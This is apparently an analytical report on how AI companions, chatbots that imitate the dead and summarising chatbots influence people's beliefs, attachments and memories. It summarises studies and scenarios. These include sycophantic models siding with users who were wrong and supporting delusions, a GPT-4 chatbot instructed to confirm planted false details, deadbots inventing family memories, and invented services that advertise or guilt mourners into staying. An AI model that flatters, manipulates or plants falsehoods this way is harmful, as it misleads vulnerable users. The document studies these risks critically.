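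These results count against the idea that a warmer chatbot is better for people. They don't show that chatbot companions fail to relieve loneliness, because people with the cold versions also talked with a chatbot every day. The researchers ran a second trial in which 1,506 people chatted only once, but they didn't assign people to the two trials at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The participants also came from the general population, and most of them may not have been lonely enough to benefit. A better test would recruit lonely people, give half of them a chatbot companion for several months, and offer the others another activity, such as a weekly phone call from a volunteer.

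### Turning affection into money

None of these trials offered people anything to buy, so they can't show whether attachment makes people spend more, though there are reasons to suspect it does. Companion apps sell subscriptions and extras, and some carry advertisements. Kirk and colleagues' reliance scale covered acting on the chatbot's advice as well as wanting to discuss problems with it, and both warmth and emotional conversation raised the score. If a restaurant paid for a companion's recommendation, that recommendation would reach someone already used to following the chatbot's suggestions.

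Criminals have long exploited affection in romance scams, where the victim sends money to a partner who doesn't exist. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the usual sequence as a first contact, an appeal to strong emotion and then a demand for money. OpenAI banned a group of accounts, very likely based in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating service aimed at men in Indonesia. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted the men. Human scammers then took over and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the men for larger and larger payments.

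The scammers' own messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't verify this, and scammers may exaggerate in reports to their bosses.

The case shows that criminals can use AI to write affectionate messages in a language they don't speak, and to court more people than they could without it. It doesn't show that AI made the courtship more convincing. Paid advertisements seem to have brought in most of the victims, and across its cases OpenAI found that how an operation reached people mattered more than its use of AI. People also carried out much of this scam themselves. A fully automated version would be cheaper to run, but nothing in this case suggests that anyone had built one.

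### How agreement changes beliefs

Attachment can change beliefs without any argument. After a month with a warm version of the chatbot, participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues were 11 points more likely to say that AI seems conscious, and about five points more likely to think that it really is conscious or has feelings. A single conversation had no clear effect on whether they thought AI was really conscious. Most people still didn't believe that it was, but even a suspicion could make a companion chatbot's pleas to stay harder to ignore, because leaving would seem to hurt someone.

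A chatbot can also strengthen a user's existing beliefs by agreeing with her. Training on users' ratings can produce this sycophancy without anyone planning it.

OpenAI missed the sycophancy in its April 2025 GPT‑4o update partly because none of its pre-release tests covered it. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests why that is a mistake, since ratings from a first conversation greatly overstated how engaging people would find a warm chatbot a month later.

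Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people's judgement. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of which the community had judged to show the poster in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. In one example from The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT‑4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

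In their most realistic experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a critical one. After eight exchanges, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or repair the situation. The effects were larger in two experiments with 1,605 people who imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those given critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given sycophantic ones.

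The sycophantic reply influenced these judgements about as much whether its tone was warm or cold and machine-like, and whether people thought an AI or a person had written it. Sycophancy is therefore a separate problem from attachment, and making a chatbot less warm wouldn't fix it. It may work partly because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. Participants also often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair".

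The experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. That makes it hard to tell how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the live conversations, nobody had judged who was at fault, so some of the people who grew more confident may have been right, though the sycophantic chatbot would have encouraged them even if they were wrong.

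Participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. That could lead to attachment, though the researchers measured only intentions after a single exchange or conversation.

### Delusions and users in crisis

A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite clear evidence against it. A sycophantic chatbot may accept a user's delusion and help to elaborate it every time the user comes back, whereas a friend might question it or suggest seeing a doctor. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT‑4o update, VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that the update had supported "outright delusions and destructive ideas".

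Such reports show that a chatbot can go along with a delusion, but not how often it makes one worse. OpenAI's 2025 figure for users with possible signs of psychosis or mania doesn't show this either, because it may include many who were already ill. Someone entering a manic episode often sleeps little and may chat all night, in which case the heavy use is a symptom. The same uncertainty affects the 2026 analysis of chat logs from delusional spirals.

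Some of the most serious claims come from lawsuits. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, a fourteen-year-old died by suicide after months of intensive conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. The resulting lawsuit alleges that the company's design encouraged emotional dependency and lacked adequate safeguards for vulnerable users. A single death can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

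Researchers can't ethically assign people with delusions to a chatbot that agrees with them, so experiments offer only indirect evidence. GPT‑4o can increase people's belief in a conspiracy theory when instructed to, and a sycophantic chatbot makes ordinary people more certain that they were right in a quarrel, but chatbots may not affect delusions in the same way.

Updates to popular chatbots offer another way to study the question. Users didn't choose when GPT‑4o became more sycophantic, so if delusional conversations became more common after the update and rarer once OpenAI withdrew it, a change in the users would be an unlikely explanation. OpenAI has the records to check this, but the update lasted only a few days, and a delusion may take weeks to develop.

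## Grief and chatbots that imitate the dead

People become attached to a companion chatbot over weeks of conversation, but a mourner who opens a deadbot may have spent decades loving the person it imitates, and often followed their advice. If attachment makes people easier to influence, a deadbot could have that advantage from its first message. The evidence on deadbots is much thinner than the evidence on political persuasion. It consists mostly of interviews, one small user study and scenarios that researchers invented.

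### How a deadbot works

Developers start with material the dead person left behind, such as text messages, emails, journals and voice recordings. *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which developers fine-tune a language model on this material, adjusting it until its vocabulary, humour and usual concerns resemble the person's. A simpler method leaves the model unchanged and adds a relative's description of the person to its instructions. A daughter might write that her father drove a bus, teased everyone and ended his calls with "mind how you go". Other software can copy a voice from recordings.

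With either method, the system predicts the answer the person would most probably have given, as Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, who studies the industry at the University of Cambridge, explains in Scientific American's *AI Offers Digital Immortality for Deceased Loved Ones*. If the daughter asks whether to sell the family house, which her father never wrote about, the model will still answer in his style. But the advice will come partly from the model's general training and from anything else the company has put in the instructions.

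The magazine Dazed distinguishes archival deadbots, which let people browse stored recordings and photographs, from generative ones, which produce new sentences. An archival deadbot can mislead by leaving things out, but it can't easily make a dead person seem to recommend a brand they never mentioned.

*Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) sets out the choices that designers of generative deadbots face. One is whether the chatbot speaks as the dead person ("I loved that garden") or about them ("Your grandmother loved that garden"). A developer can switch between the two by changing the model's instructions.

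Companies sell deadbots in different ways. Project December charges a small fee for text conversations with a simulation of anyone, living or dead. According to Practical Ethics' *On Grief and Griefbots* (2023), HereAfter AI records people's life stories while they are alive and promotes the result as a gift for occasions such as Mother's Day, and You, Only Virtual promises customers they will never have to say goodbye. A company that depends on subscriptions or advertisements gains when a mourner keeps coming back, whereas one that charges once gains little.

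### Why a mourner might be easier to influence

Under many older approaches to grief, mourners were supposed to detach themselves from the dead. The theory of continuing bonds holds that a lasting inner tie can be part of healthy mourning. People maintain such ties by visiting a grave, keeping a husband's coat or talking with him in their heads. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which these bonds helped people say goodbye, settle unfinished business and find guidance on practical matters. A widow who imagines her husband's advice draws on her own memory of him, whereas a deadbot's answer comes from software that a company controls.

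Stroebe and Schut's dual-process model describes healthy grieving as moving back and forth between two kinds of activity. Mourners sometimes focus on the loss itself, yearning for the person and going over what happened. At other times they rebuild their lives, perhaps by learning to manage the household money or making new friends.

People who get stuck on one side have a higher risk of prolonged grief disorder. This is grief that exceeds what is normal in the person's culture and still causes severe distress or prevents them from functioning after at least six months (in the World Health Organization's classification) or twelve (in the American psychiatric manual). About 10% of bereaved people develop it, according to *The "Conversation" about Loss* (Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues, 2023).

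A deadbot is available at any hour, so a mourner who can't stop yearning for the dead person has a strong reason to keep returning to it. One person interviewed for *Remember You* (2026) compared a deadbot to a crutch. Each visit gives whoever controls the deadbot another chance to influence the mourner. Hatherley and colleagues note that bereaved people often hide a continuing bond with the dead from friends and family for fear of seeming unhealthy, so the mourner may have nobody to discuss the deadbot's advice with.

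Grief can also make people believe things they would otherwise doubt. Rebecca Nolan was building a chatbot of her late father when she learned that her mother was dying. She had been wary of the project from the start, but part of her hoped that if it worked, she wouldn't have to lose her mother as well.

Tomasz Hollanek, an ethicist at Cambridge, predicted in a university announcement that strong bonds with deadbots will make people "particularly vulnerable to manipulation". Neither Xygkou and colleagues nor Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, tested this. Both teams asked mourners what their conversations were like, but didn't try to change their beliefs or sell them anything. To measure the vulnerability, researchers could give bereaved volunteers the same harmless recommendation from either a deadbot or an ordinary chatbot, and count how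 many in each group followed it.

A mourner may trust a chatbot that has a familiar voice, but she also knows how the person talked and might notice when something is wrong with the imitation.

### What 16 mourners made of two versions

Manning and colleagues had 16 adults, aged 22 to 50, try both a first-person and a third-person deadbot of someone they had lost. Participants first described the person's character and way of talking. GPT‑4 worked only from these descriptions, without messages or recordings from the dead. During a video call, participants typed messages to each version for about 20 minutes, in varying order, and gave an interview. They knew that a researcher was passing their messages to the model and checking its replies before sending them on, which took 60 to 90 seconds each time.

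Even so, the first-person version moved many participants. One man felt he was actually talking with his grandfather. Another participant said she was getting "the closure I needed so bad". A third, whose grandmother had once promised to visit her after death, thanked the chatbot for keeping the promise and asked it to come again.

The researchers conclude that participants consistently found the first-person version more compelling, but they don't report how many preferred it. At least one woman preferred the third-person version because the first-person one was "almost too real". Another thought the third-person version was more like her grandmother, who used to talk at people rather than with them.

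The third-person version created less distance than its designers intended. Several participants addressed it as "grandma" or "grandpa" right after it introduced itself as speaking about that person. Nobody treated the first-person version as a narrator. A rule that deadbots must speak in the third person might therefore create little distance for a mourner who wants a conversation.

Participants cared more about tone than about facts. Some accepted vague or generic details if the reply felt right. One wrong word could ruin the effect. One man's deadbot got his stepfather's background right but used a greeting his stepfather would never have used, and the man couldn't get back into the conversation. Another participant's chatbot tried Spanish endearments other than "mija", the one her grandmother would have used. She noticed the mistake but carried on.

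This suggests that people could notice an advertisement that doesn't sound like the dead person, but might miss a false statement that does. Participants also asked about things they had never known or had forgotten, so they couldn't check the answers. Those answers might even change what they remember about the person.

The participants were largely positive about the experience but worried about long-term use. One feared coming to rely on the voice, like people who fall in love with AI characters. Another didn't know if he would like who he became after months of use. But they worried mostly about other people. One participant's brother was still asking, months after a woman's death, how she could have done this to him, and the participant thought he could become addicted to looking for an answer. The Debrief reports that all 16 would be willing to use the technology again, a figure the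 paper doesn't give.

A single session can't show whether such worries are justified. The participants had also volunteered to try a deadbot, and most were not newly bereaved. According to the paper's list, ten had lost a grandparent and only two had lost someone within the past year, though the paper's text contradicts the list about whom two participants had lost. A recently widowed person might react much more strongly. But the appeal of a warm chatbot can fade, as it did in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues.

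### Mourners who already used chatbots

Xygkou and colleagues interviewed nine men and one woman who had decided on their own to use chatbots after a death. Only five had used one to simulate the person they had lost. The others talked with Replika as a friend or romantic partner, so much of the study is about companionship during grief rather than chatbots that imitate the dead.

One man had never been close to his father and used Project December to have the conversation they had missed. The simulation offered to pray for him, as his father would have, and he found this touching. The woman in the study talked with a simulation of her father late at night, partly because she didn't want to tire her family and friends by repeating herself, though she still found talking to them more effective. A man who had simulated his dead fiancée said he used the chatbot to refresh his memory of her so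 that he could connect with that memory, not with the chatbot.

Many mourners said they still valued their friends and families, although the researchers had expected that some might withdraw from other people. One widower said Replika had given him the confidence to go out again. Most complaints were about technical failures. The chatbots forgot what people had just told them or produced nonsense, and one user's Replika acted as though it was angry with him for no reason he could find.

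Xygkou and colleagues call the feedback almost overwhelmingly positive. But they recruited current and former chatbot users, mostly through online forums, and someone who tried a deadbot once and hated it was unlikely to volunteer. The researchers acknowledge that this may be why they found nobody who had failed to connect with a chatbot. The study also had no comparison group, and many people's grief eases with time anyway.

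No published controlled trial appears to have tested whether a deadbot eases or worsens grief. *Digital grief technology to support bereavement* (2026), a systematic review, included only 30 articles, even though it covered online support groups, memorial websites and virtual reality as well as chatbots. Researchers could test a deadbot the way they have tested online self-help for grief. In *Testing the Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Loss and Bereavement*, Welzel, Pabst and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 177 older adults with symptoms of prolonged grief to an online self-help programme without a deadbot or to a control group.

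### Advertisements, unwanted messages and contracts

*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) uses three stories, each about an invented service, to explore how companies could misuse deadbots. The paper stresses that all three services were already technically possible and legal to build.

In the first story, Bianca uploads her grandmother's text and voice messages to an app called MaNana. She can't afford the €50-a-month subscription, so she chooses the free version, which includes advertisements after a trial period. One evening she calls the deadbot while making carbonara from her grandmother's recipe, and it suggests ordering the dish from a delivery service. Bianca is shocked because her grandmother would never have said that, and she starts to see the deadbot as a corporate puppet.

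The advertisement fails because it is out of character. If the deadbot had recommended a brand of bacon for the recipe, Bianca might not have noticed the advertising. The trial period also gives her time to get used to the voice before the advertisements begin. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska do not name a real deadbot that has advertised this way, though some companion apps carry advertisements.

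In the story about Stay, Henry, who is dying, secretly makes a deadbot of himself for his adult children, Rebecca and Simon. Simon doesn't want to use it and ignores the invitation. He then receives a barrage of reminders, including emails written by the deadbot. These are harder to delete than ordinary marketing emails because they seem to come from his father.

The paper doesn't identify a deadbot service that has sent such messages, but it cites earlier work by Elaine Kasket on the experience of "being stalked by the dead". Dazed reports that Meta has patented a system that could keep a dead user's account posting, liking and commenting. A patent doesn't mean the system will be released, but one like it could reach mourners who never asked for it.

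Rebecca's story shows how hard it could be to stop using a deadbot. She finds it comforting at first, but the daily conversations wear her out. She feels guilty about stopping because her father, Henry, wanted her to use it, and she worries about what will happen to the deadbot if she does. When she asks the company to deactivate it, the company refuses because Henry paid for 20 years in advance. Bianca has a similar problem, since MaNana lets her delete her account but not the deadbot.

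Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska give no real example of a company refusing to switch off a deadbot, but they do describe how Project December had to suspend its service for a time after OpenAI reportedly cut off the site's access to GPT‑3 for breaking safety guidelines. Mourners can therefore lose a deadbot they want to keep. A company could exploit the fear of such a loss by telling a customer who tries to cancel that she will never hear her mother's voice again. This would resemble the clinging messages some companion apps send when users say goodbye, but the customer would be grieving a real person.

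Henry's consent did not protect his children, so Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose that a deadbot's intended users should also have to agree before it contacts them and be able to stop at any time. The dead person's consent still matters when a deadbot influences mourners, because they give weight to words that seem to come from someone they loved. If Bianca's grandmother never agreed to recommend anything, an advertisement in her voice misleads Bianca about whose advice it is.

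In the remaining story, eight-year-old Sam talks with a deadbot that his mother helped make before she died. When he speaks of her in the past tense, it corrects him and says she will always be there for him. Later it starts to describe meeting him in person. Sam could come to believe that his mother is going to return, even though nobody intended to deceive him.

The researchers knew of no deadbot service aimed at children in 2024, but children can still use one. Xygkou and colleagues interviewed a software engineer who had built a simulation of his dead father and let his daughter talk with it on special days. He stepped in to explain when it couldn't answer her questions. Sam's father, by contrast, assumes the app is helping and doesn't notice his son's confusion.

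### Do deadbots obstruct mourning?

Some critics fear that deadbots harm mourners even without advertisements or unwanted messages. Hatherley and colleagues argue that deadbots could help people if therapists used them. The two cases disagree on four points:

| Point at issue | Deadbots obstruct mourning | Deadbots could help in therapy |
|---|---|---|
| What mourning requires | Accepting the death and returning to life | Facing the loss and rebuilding a life, often while keeping a bond |
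| What a deadbot provides | A substitute for the dead person | A partner for the imagined conversations that therapists already use |
| What users believe | They start to treat it as the person | They know they are taking part in a fiction |
| Who limits its use | Nobody | The therapist |

The therapy case is stronger on what mourning requires. If a continuing bond can be healthy, talking to the dead isn't in itself a failure to accept that they are gone. But critics can object without taking such a strict view of mourning, because the dual-process model also implies that a mourner can spend too much time on the loss. Even if every conversation was comforting, a deadbot could do harm by taking up evenings that the mourner might have spent with friends.

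It is less clear whether a deadbot works like the exercises therapists already use. In the empty chair exercise, a patient speaks to an empty chair as if the dead person were sitting in it, and has to imagine any reply. A deadbot supplies one, which may be a welcome surprise. One participant in the study by Manning and colleagues wondered how the chatbot had known to ask whether they were looking after their own heart as well as everyone else's. But the reply could be cruel or absurd, and the patient might take it as the dead person's real opinion. Critics worry that a mourner may move from remembering someone to trying to replace them. The man who used a chatbot to refresh his memory of his fiancée shows that this doesn't always happen.

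Most of the evidence suggests that users know they are taking part in a fiction. Hatherley and colleagues draw on the philosophers Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler, who compare using a deadbot to a game of make-believe. Joshua Barbeau, who simulated his dead fiancée with Project December, said he knew it wasn't really her but that "your emotions are not an intellectual thing". Christi Angel also knew she was using an AI system, yet she felt she was talking to her dead partner. A deadbot might influence people through this feeling even if they always know it is an AI system, much as a film can frighten someone who knows it is fiction. Nolan's half-formed hope shows that people in acute grief may not always separate what they feel from what they know.

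The strongest argument for using deadbots in therapy is that a therapist would be in charge, rather than the mourner or the company. The therapist could decide whether a patient was ready, watch how she reacted and end the exercise. If the clinic paid a fixed price, the supplier would also have less reason to prolong her use. These safeguards would be much weaker if the patient could also open the deadbot at home every night. Several of the mourners Xygkou and colleagues interviewed preferred a human therapist for professional help, and one said he wouldn't recommend a chatbot as a grieving person's only recourse.

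The case for using deadbots in therapy therefore doesn't show that the ones now on sale are safe. Hatherley and colleagues accept this, and say there isn't yet enough evidence that deadbots are safe or effective in therapy either. A trial could compare the empty chair exercise with and without a deadbot, then measure patients' symptoms and social lives over the following year.

Hatherley and colleagues also propose making a deadbot as a form of art therapy, like drawing the dead person or putting together a scrapbook. The patient could choose which messages to include and how the deadbot should sound. She might benefit from that work even if she rarely talked with the finished deadbot, and it would then have few chances to influence her.

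## False memories formed in conversation with AI

Some mourners who tried a deadbot asked it about things they had forgotten, and its answers could change what they remember about the dead person. A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen or that happened differently. Experiments show that chatbots can produce false memories of a video or an article. The only evidence that deadbots do the same to memories of a person comes from interviews.

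### How a suggestion becomes part of a memory

People rebuild an event each time they remember it, filling the gaps with expectations, general knowledge and things they have heard since. The added details can later feel as vivid as the real ones, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*.

In 1974, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. People gave higher estimates if the question used the verb "smashed" than if it used a milder one such as "hit". SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) recounts that, a week later, those who had heard "smashed" were also more likely to say they had seen broken glass, although there was none in the film.

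Loftus said in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality* that one of the most powerful techniques for creating false memories is to slip a falsehood into a question that seems to be about something else. For example, a witness asked whether there was a camera near the robbers' car will search her memory for a camera, and may picture a car that was never there.

Giving someone a false memory differs from changing their opinion. A person who hears an argument for a lower speed limit can weigh it and ask who is making it. But people normally treat their own memories as evidence and judge other claims against them, so someone with a false memory can reason correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

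### A chatbot that questions witnesses

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. After the participants had played Pac-Man for a few minutes, the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. The control group got no misleading questions. The second group filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of the five was whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", though the robbers had arrived on foot. The third group got the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script. The fourth got them from a chatbot running on GPT‑4, which also commented on their answers.

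The researchers had instructed GPT‑4 to confirm the false details. When one participant answered yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot said this was correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the participant's attention to detail. Another participant doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this answer didn't match the records, but that the tattoo might have been hard to notice. The participant later reported seeing the tattoo.

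The table shows the average share of the five false details that people reported remembering.

| Group | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT‑4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These figures are shares of the planted details, though the paper sometimes describes them as shares of users. People who talked with GPT‑4 accepted an average of 1.82 of the five planted details.

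The scripted chatbot was not clearly more misleading than the survey, so the feedback seems to have mattered more than the chat format. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which confirming a witness's mistakes had a similar effect.

Over the week, false memories did not fade in the GPT‑4 group but nearly doubled in the control group, so the gap between the groups narrowed from about 26 percentage points to 16. The control group had not seen the misleading questions, but questions in the memory test about details such as the tattoo may have been enough to suggest them.

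People in the GPT‑4 group were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group was, though still much less confident than in their accurate ones. Participants believed the chatbot was working for the police, so some may have deferred to it. Someone who reported a tattoo, for example, may have trusted the records without picturing one, but would still give a court the same wrong answer as someone who did picture it.

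The experiment shows what a chatbot can do when instructed to mislead, but not how often an ordinary chatbot would mislead people. A sycophantic chatbot could produce a milder version of the effect by agreeing with a user's mistaken account of an event, such as a quarrel.

### Falsehoods in chats, summaries and photographs

Pat Pataranutaporn and other members of the group then tested a chatbot that slipped misinformation into an ordinary discussion. NEWSru.co.il's *Диалоги с ИИ способствуют формированию ложных воспоминаний, внедряя в разговоры дезинформацию* reports that 180 people each read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read an AI-written summary of the article, others discussed it with a chatbot, and a control group did neither. In both the summaries and the discussions, the AI either kept to the facts or mixed false details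 with true ones. Everyone then answered 15 questions about the article's contents.

In *Slip through the chat*, people who talked with the misleading chatbot had the most false memories, 2.92 times as many as the control group. They also remembered the fewest true details, and were less confident in those memories than people who had received accurate information. So a misleading conversation may weaken accurate memories as well as add false ones.

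The misleading summary had only a slight effect, which could have been due to chance. But each group had only 36 people, too few to reliably detect a moderate effect, and a larger experiment has since found a strong one. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno showed people a 25-second animation of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign. One or two days later, participants read a summary written by ChatGPT. The researchers had changed half the summaries to name the wrong sign. Among the 328 people in the analysis, 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary chose the right sign afterwards, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one.

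The researchers had asked participants to answer from the video, not the summary, according to Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories*. They had also told some participants that an AI wrote the summary and others that a human did. Among those who read a misleading summary, 46.3% of the people told it was by an AI chose correctly, compared with 43.4% of those told it was by a human, which is no clear difference. People's trust in AI didn't matter either, according to TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge*, which also gives these figures.

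The same results could occur without anyone losing a memory, although SmarterArticles concludes that readers had replaced part of their memory with the version in the text. If 45% of people remembered the sign and everyone else believed the summary, 45% would be right after a misleading summary and everyone would be right after an accurate one. Including a group whose summary didn't mention the sign would have helped to separate the two explanations. The timing probably also made the effect larger. In the original stop-sign experiments, which Loftus and two colleagues ran in 1978, misleading information reduced accuracy more when people received it just before the memory test than straight after the event.

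Chatbots also make mistakes that researchers did not plant. Sim and her co-authors asked ChatGPT and Gemini for 20 neutral summaries of the animations, and 19 failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. The sample was small, drawn from two short clips, and the version of Gemini was old and lightweight. Some errors are too absurd to mislead anyone, while others, such as a wrong road sign, are much easier to believe. TecnoAndroid mentions an absurd one in an AI-written police report, which said an officer had turned into a frog because the software had picked up the soundtrack of a Disney film.

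AI-altered pictures can also create false memories. *Synthetic human memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 200 people saw a set of photographs and, a few minutes later, saw either the same photographs or versions that AI had edited, animated or both. The edited and animated versions produced up to twice as many false memories as the originals, according to the MIT Media Lab, where the group works. An earlier version of the paper (2024) gives the example of a phone that automatically removes bystanders from a picture. The owner might later testify that nobody else was there. A mourner who uses software to animate an old family photograph could alter her own memory in the same way.

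### What 26 deadbot users said about their memories

The participants in these experiments had no personal connection to the robbery or the road accident, but people can also form false memories of their own lives. Chan and colleagues cite a well-known experiment in which 25% of participants came to report a false childhood memory of getting lost in a shopping mall, and a larger replication in which 35% did. Participants were told the story came from a relative. A deadbot also tells stories as a relative, and it may have enough information about the family to make them plausible.

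For *Remember You*, Yifan Li and Xingyu Lan of Fudan University in Shanghai interviewed 26 people in China who had used a deadbot for at least a month. Most had simulated a parent or grandparent, and one had simulated a celebrity. Seventeen had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, sometimes alongside other software.

Users chose what the deadbot would know. One woman told it how she and her boyfriend had met and fallen in love. Another told it about her grandmother's warm memories, illnesses and youthful regrets but left out anything the family might be ashamed of. Users also corrected the deadbot. One woman told her simulated father that he had never talked to her that way. One man excused the chatbot's lapses by reasoning that his uncle was old and would naturally forget things.

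The chatbot then built its replies from the details users had given it. One participant said these conversations had deepened her once-vague memories of her grandmother. She would not have rehearsed the details she had left out in the same way. Another participant said she would gradually forget her father's stubbornness and sternness because she didn't want him "to become like that".

Many participants worried about becoming dependent. One man was afraid to treat the simulation of his friend as a real friend, because he would be hurt again when he remembered it was only an AI. Errors sometimes helped users keep their distance by reminding them that they were talking to an AI, and a more accurate deadbot would give them fewer of these reminders.

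The woman who had left out the family's secrets showed the deadbot an old photograph, and it replied that the day had been very windy. It said that it had told her to wear her scarf, but that she had wrapped the scarf around her grandmother's neck instead. She had no memory of this, and she couldn't tell whether she had forgotten it or the chatbot had made it up.

Her uncertainty shows how a false memory might begin, though it isn't one yet. In a year, she might remember the scarf but forget where she had heard about it. Interviews can establish that people have such experiences and how they make sense of them, but not how common the experiences are. Also, nobody had recorded what these participants remembered before they started using a deadbot.

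Interviews may also miss the most serious cases. If the woman had fully accepted the story about the scarf, she would probably have told the interviewers it was a real memory, and they couldn't have known it was false. But the interviewers' questions may also have encouraged reports of change. The interview guide includes questions about whether people were creating new memories with the AI and whether it had "subtly influenced" their actual ones.

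Li and Lan describe a progression in which deadbots first reinforce memories, then idealise the dead person, and finally blend new memories with old ones. But their account relies on people's own recollection of how their memories changed. The study also had no comparison group, and mourners without deadbots idealise the dead too. In a stronger test, bereaved volunteers would write down what they remember, half would be randomly given a deadbot and the rest a photograph album, and everyone would write down their memories again some months later.

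### Ward's argument about mnemonic distortion

The Oxford philosopher Helena Ward argues that deadbots can corrupt the memories they are supposed to preserve. Her paper *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion* appeared in Philosophy & Technology in November 2026, and SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) quotes its main claims. Mnemonic distortion happens when a deadbot misrepresents a dead person and the misrepresentation enters the user's memory, so that the user's idea of that person comes partly from the deadbot. It is an epistemic harm, meaning that it damages what the user knows.

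Ward's argument begins with the observation that deadbots use the same voice whether a reply echoes something the dead person wrote, extrapolates from their views, or is entirely invented. She calls this boundary conflation and compares it to reading a partly made-up biography of an author one already knows well, where the reader believes the invented passages because the familiar ones are correct.

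She adds that people overestimate the accuracy of language models and give more credit to a source that responds to them than to one that doesn't. Grief can also impair their thinking. Users can form new beliefs about the dead person even if they only want to feel close to them. A daughter who asks her simulated father about today's news will still form a belief about what he would have thought. A photograph gives her no new claims about him, though the image experiments suggest that an edited one can.

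The interviews partly support the comparison with a biography. Users did challenge the chatbot, but mostly when it contradicted something they knew. The scarf story fitted what the woman knew about her grandmother, so she had nothing to correct.

### Have mourners always reshaped their memories?

A defender of deadbots could reply that people have always reshaped their memories of the dead. *Generative Ghosts* traces grave markers back to nearly 3000 BC and describes obituaries as another long-established way of remembering people. Neither usually dwells on a person's faults. Ward accepts much of this, agreeing that people rebuild their memories even without deadbots and that a daughter may remember her father differently after picturing what he would have said or listening to her brother's stories about him.

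The reply is convincing about idealisation, but less so about the scarf. A kind eulogy could also have helped the woman who wanted to forget her father's sternness, and the choice to forget was largely hers. If a brother had told the scarf story, he might have been wrong, but he might also have been there, and the granddaughter could have asked him what else he remembered. The chatbot had witnessed nothing, yet it told the story as her grandmother, the only other person who would have known.

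The closest older practice may be a séance, in which a medium speaks as the dead person. This precedent suggests that the risk from deadbots is not entirely new, but it is no reason to endorse them. A deadbot also has far more opportunities than a medium to add details, because a mourner can talk with it every night.

Some mourners may accept a little distortion if it comforts them. One participant in *Remember You* felt guilty for having once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She felt that the simulation forgave her, and this helped even though she knew it wasn't real. A made-up detail such as a scarf is probably harmless too, but an invented remark about who should inherit the house could divide a family.

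Whoever controls a deadbot could also plant such details on purpose. In the earlier tea company example, the deadbot might mention the brand the dead woman "always" bought. Her son might discount an advertisement, but he would have no reason to discount something he had come to remember as a fact about his mother. Nobody has tested whether a deadbot can do this. The experiments with misleading chatbots make it plausible, although a son may be harder to mislead because he knows far more about his mother than a participant knows about a robbery he watched once.

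Ward holds that the risk depends on how developers design deadbots. Developers could make a deadbot show which message or recording each event it describes came from. The woman could then have seen that nothing supported the story about the scarf. A general notice that an AI wrote the replies would probably help less, since a similar label didn't protect people who read the misleading summaries. Neither remedy is easy to apply to a general-purpose chatbot such as Doubao, because users can turn it into a deadbot with a description and a few stories.

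## What can be influenced during sleep

Chatbots have given false memories to people who were awake, but sleep researchers have tried to influence sleeping people with recorded words, sounds and smells. No language model chose the cues in the experiments below, so anything the results suggest about AI is an inference.

Popular accounts often run together four things that someone might do to a sleeping man:

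- Change the theme of his dream, so that he dreams about tea.
- Strengthen a memory, so that he can better recall a list of teas he studied that evening.
- Change a preference, so that he likes one familiar brand more than another.
- Implant a belief, so that he wakes up convinced that tea cures colds.

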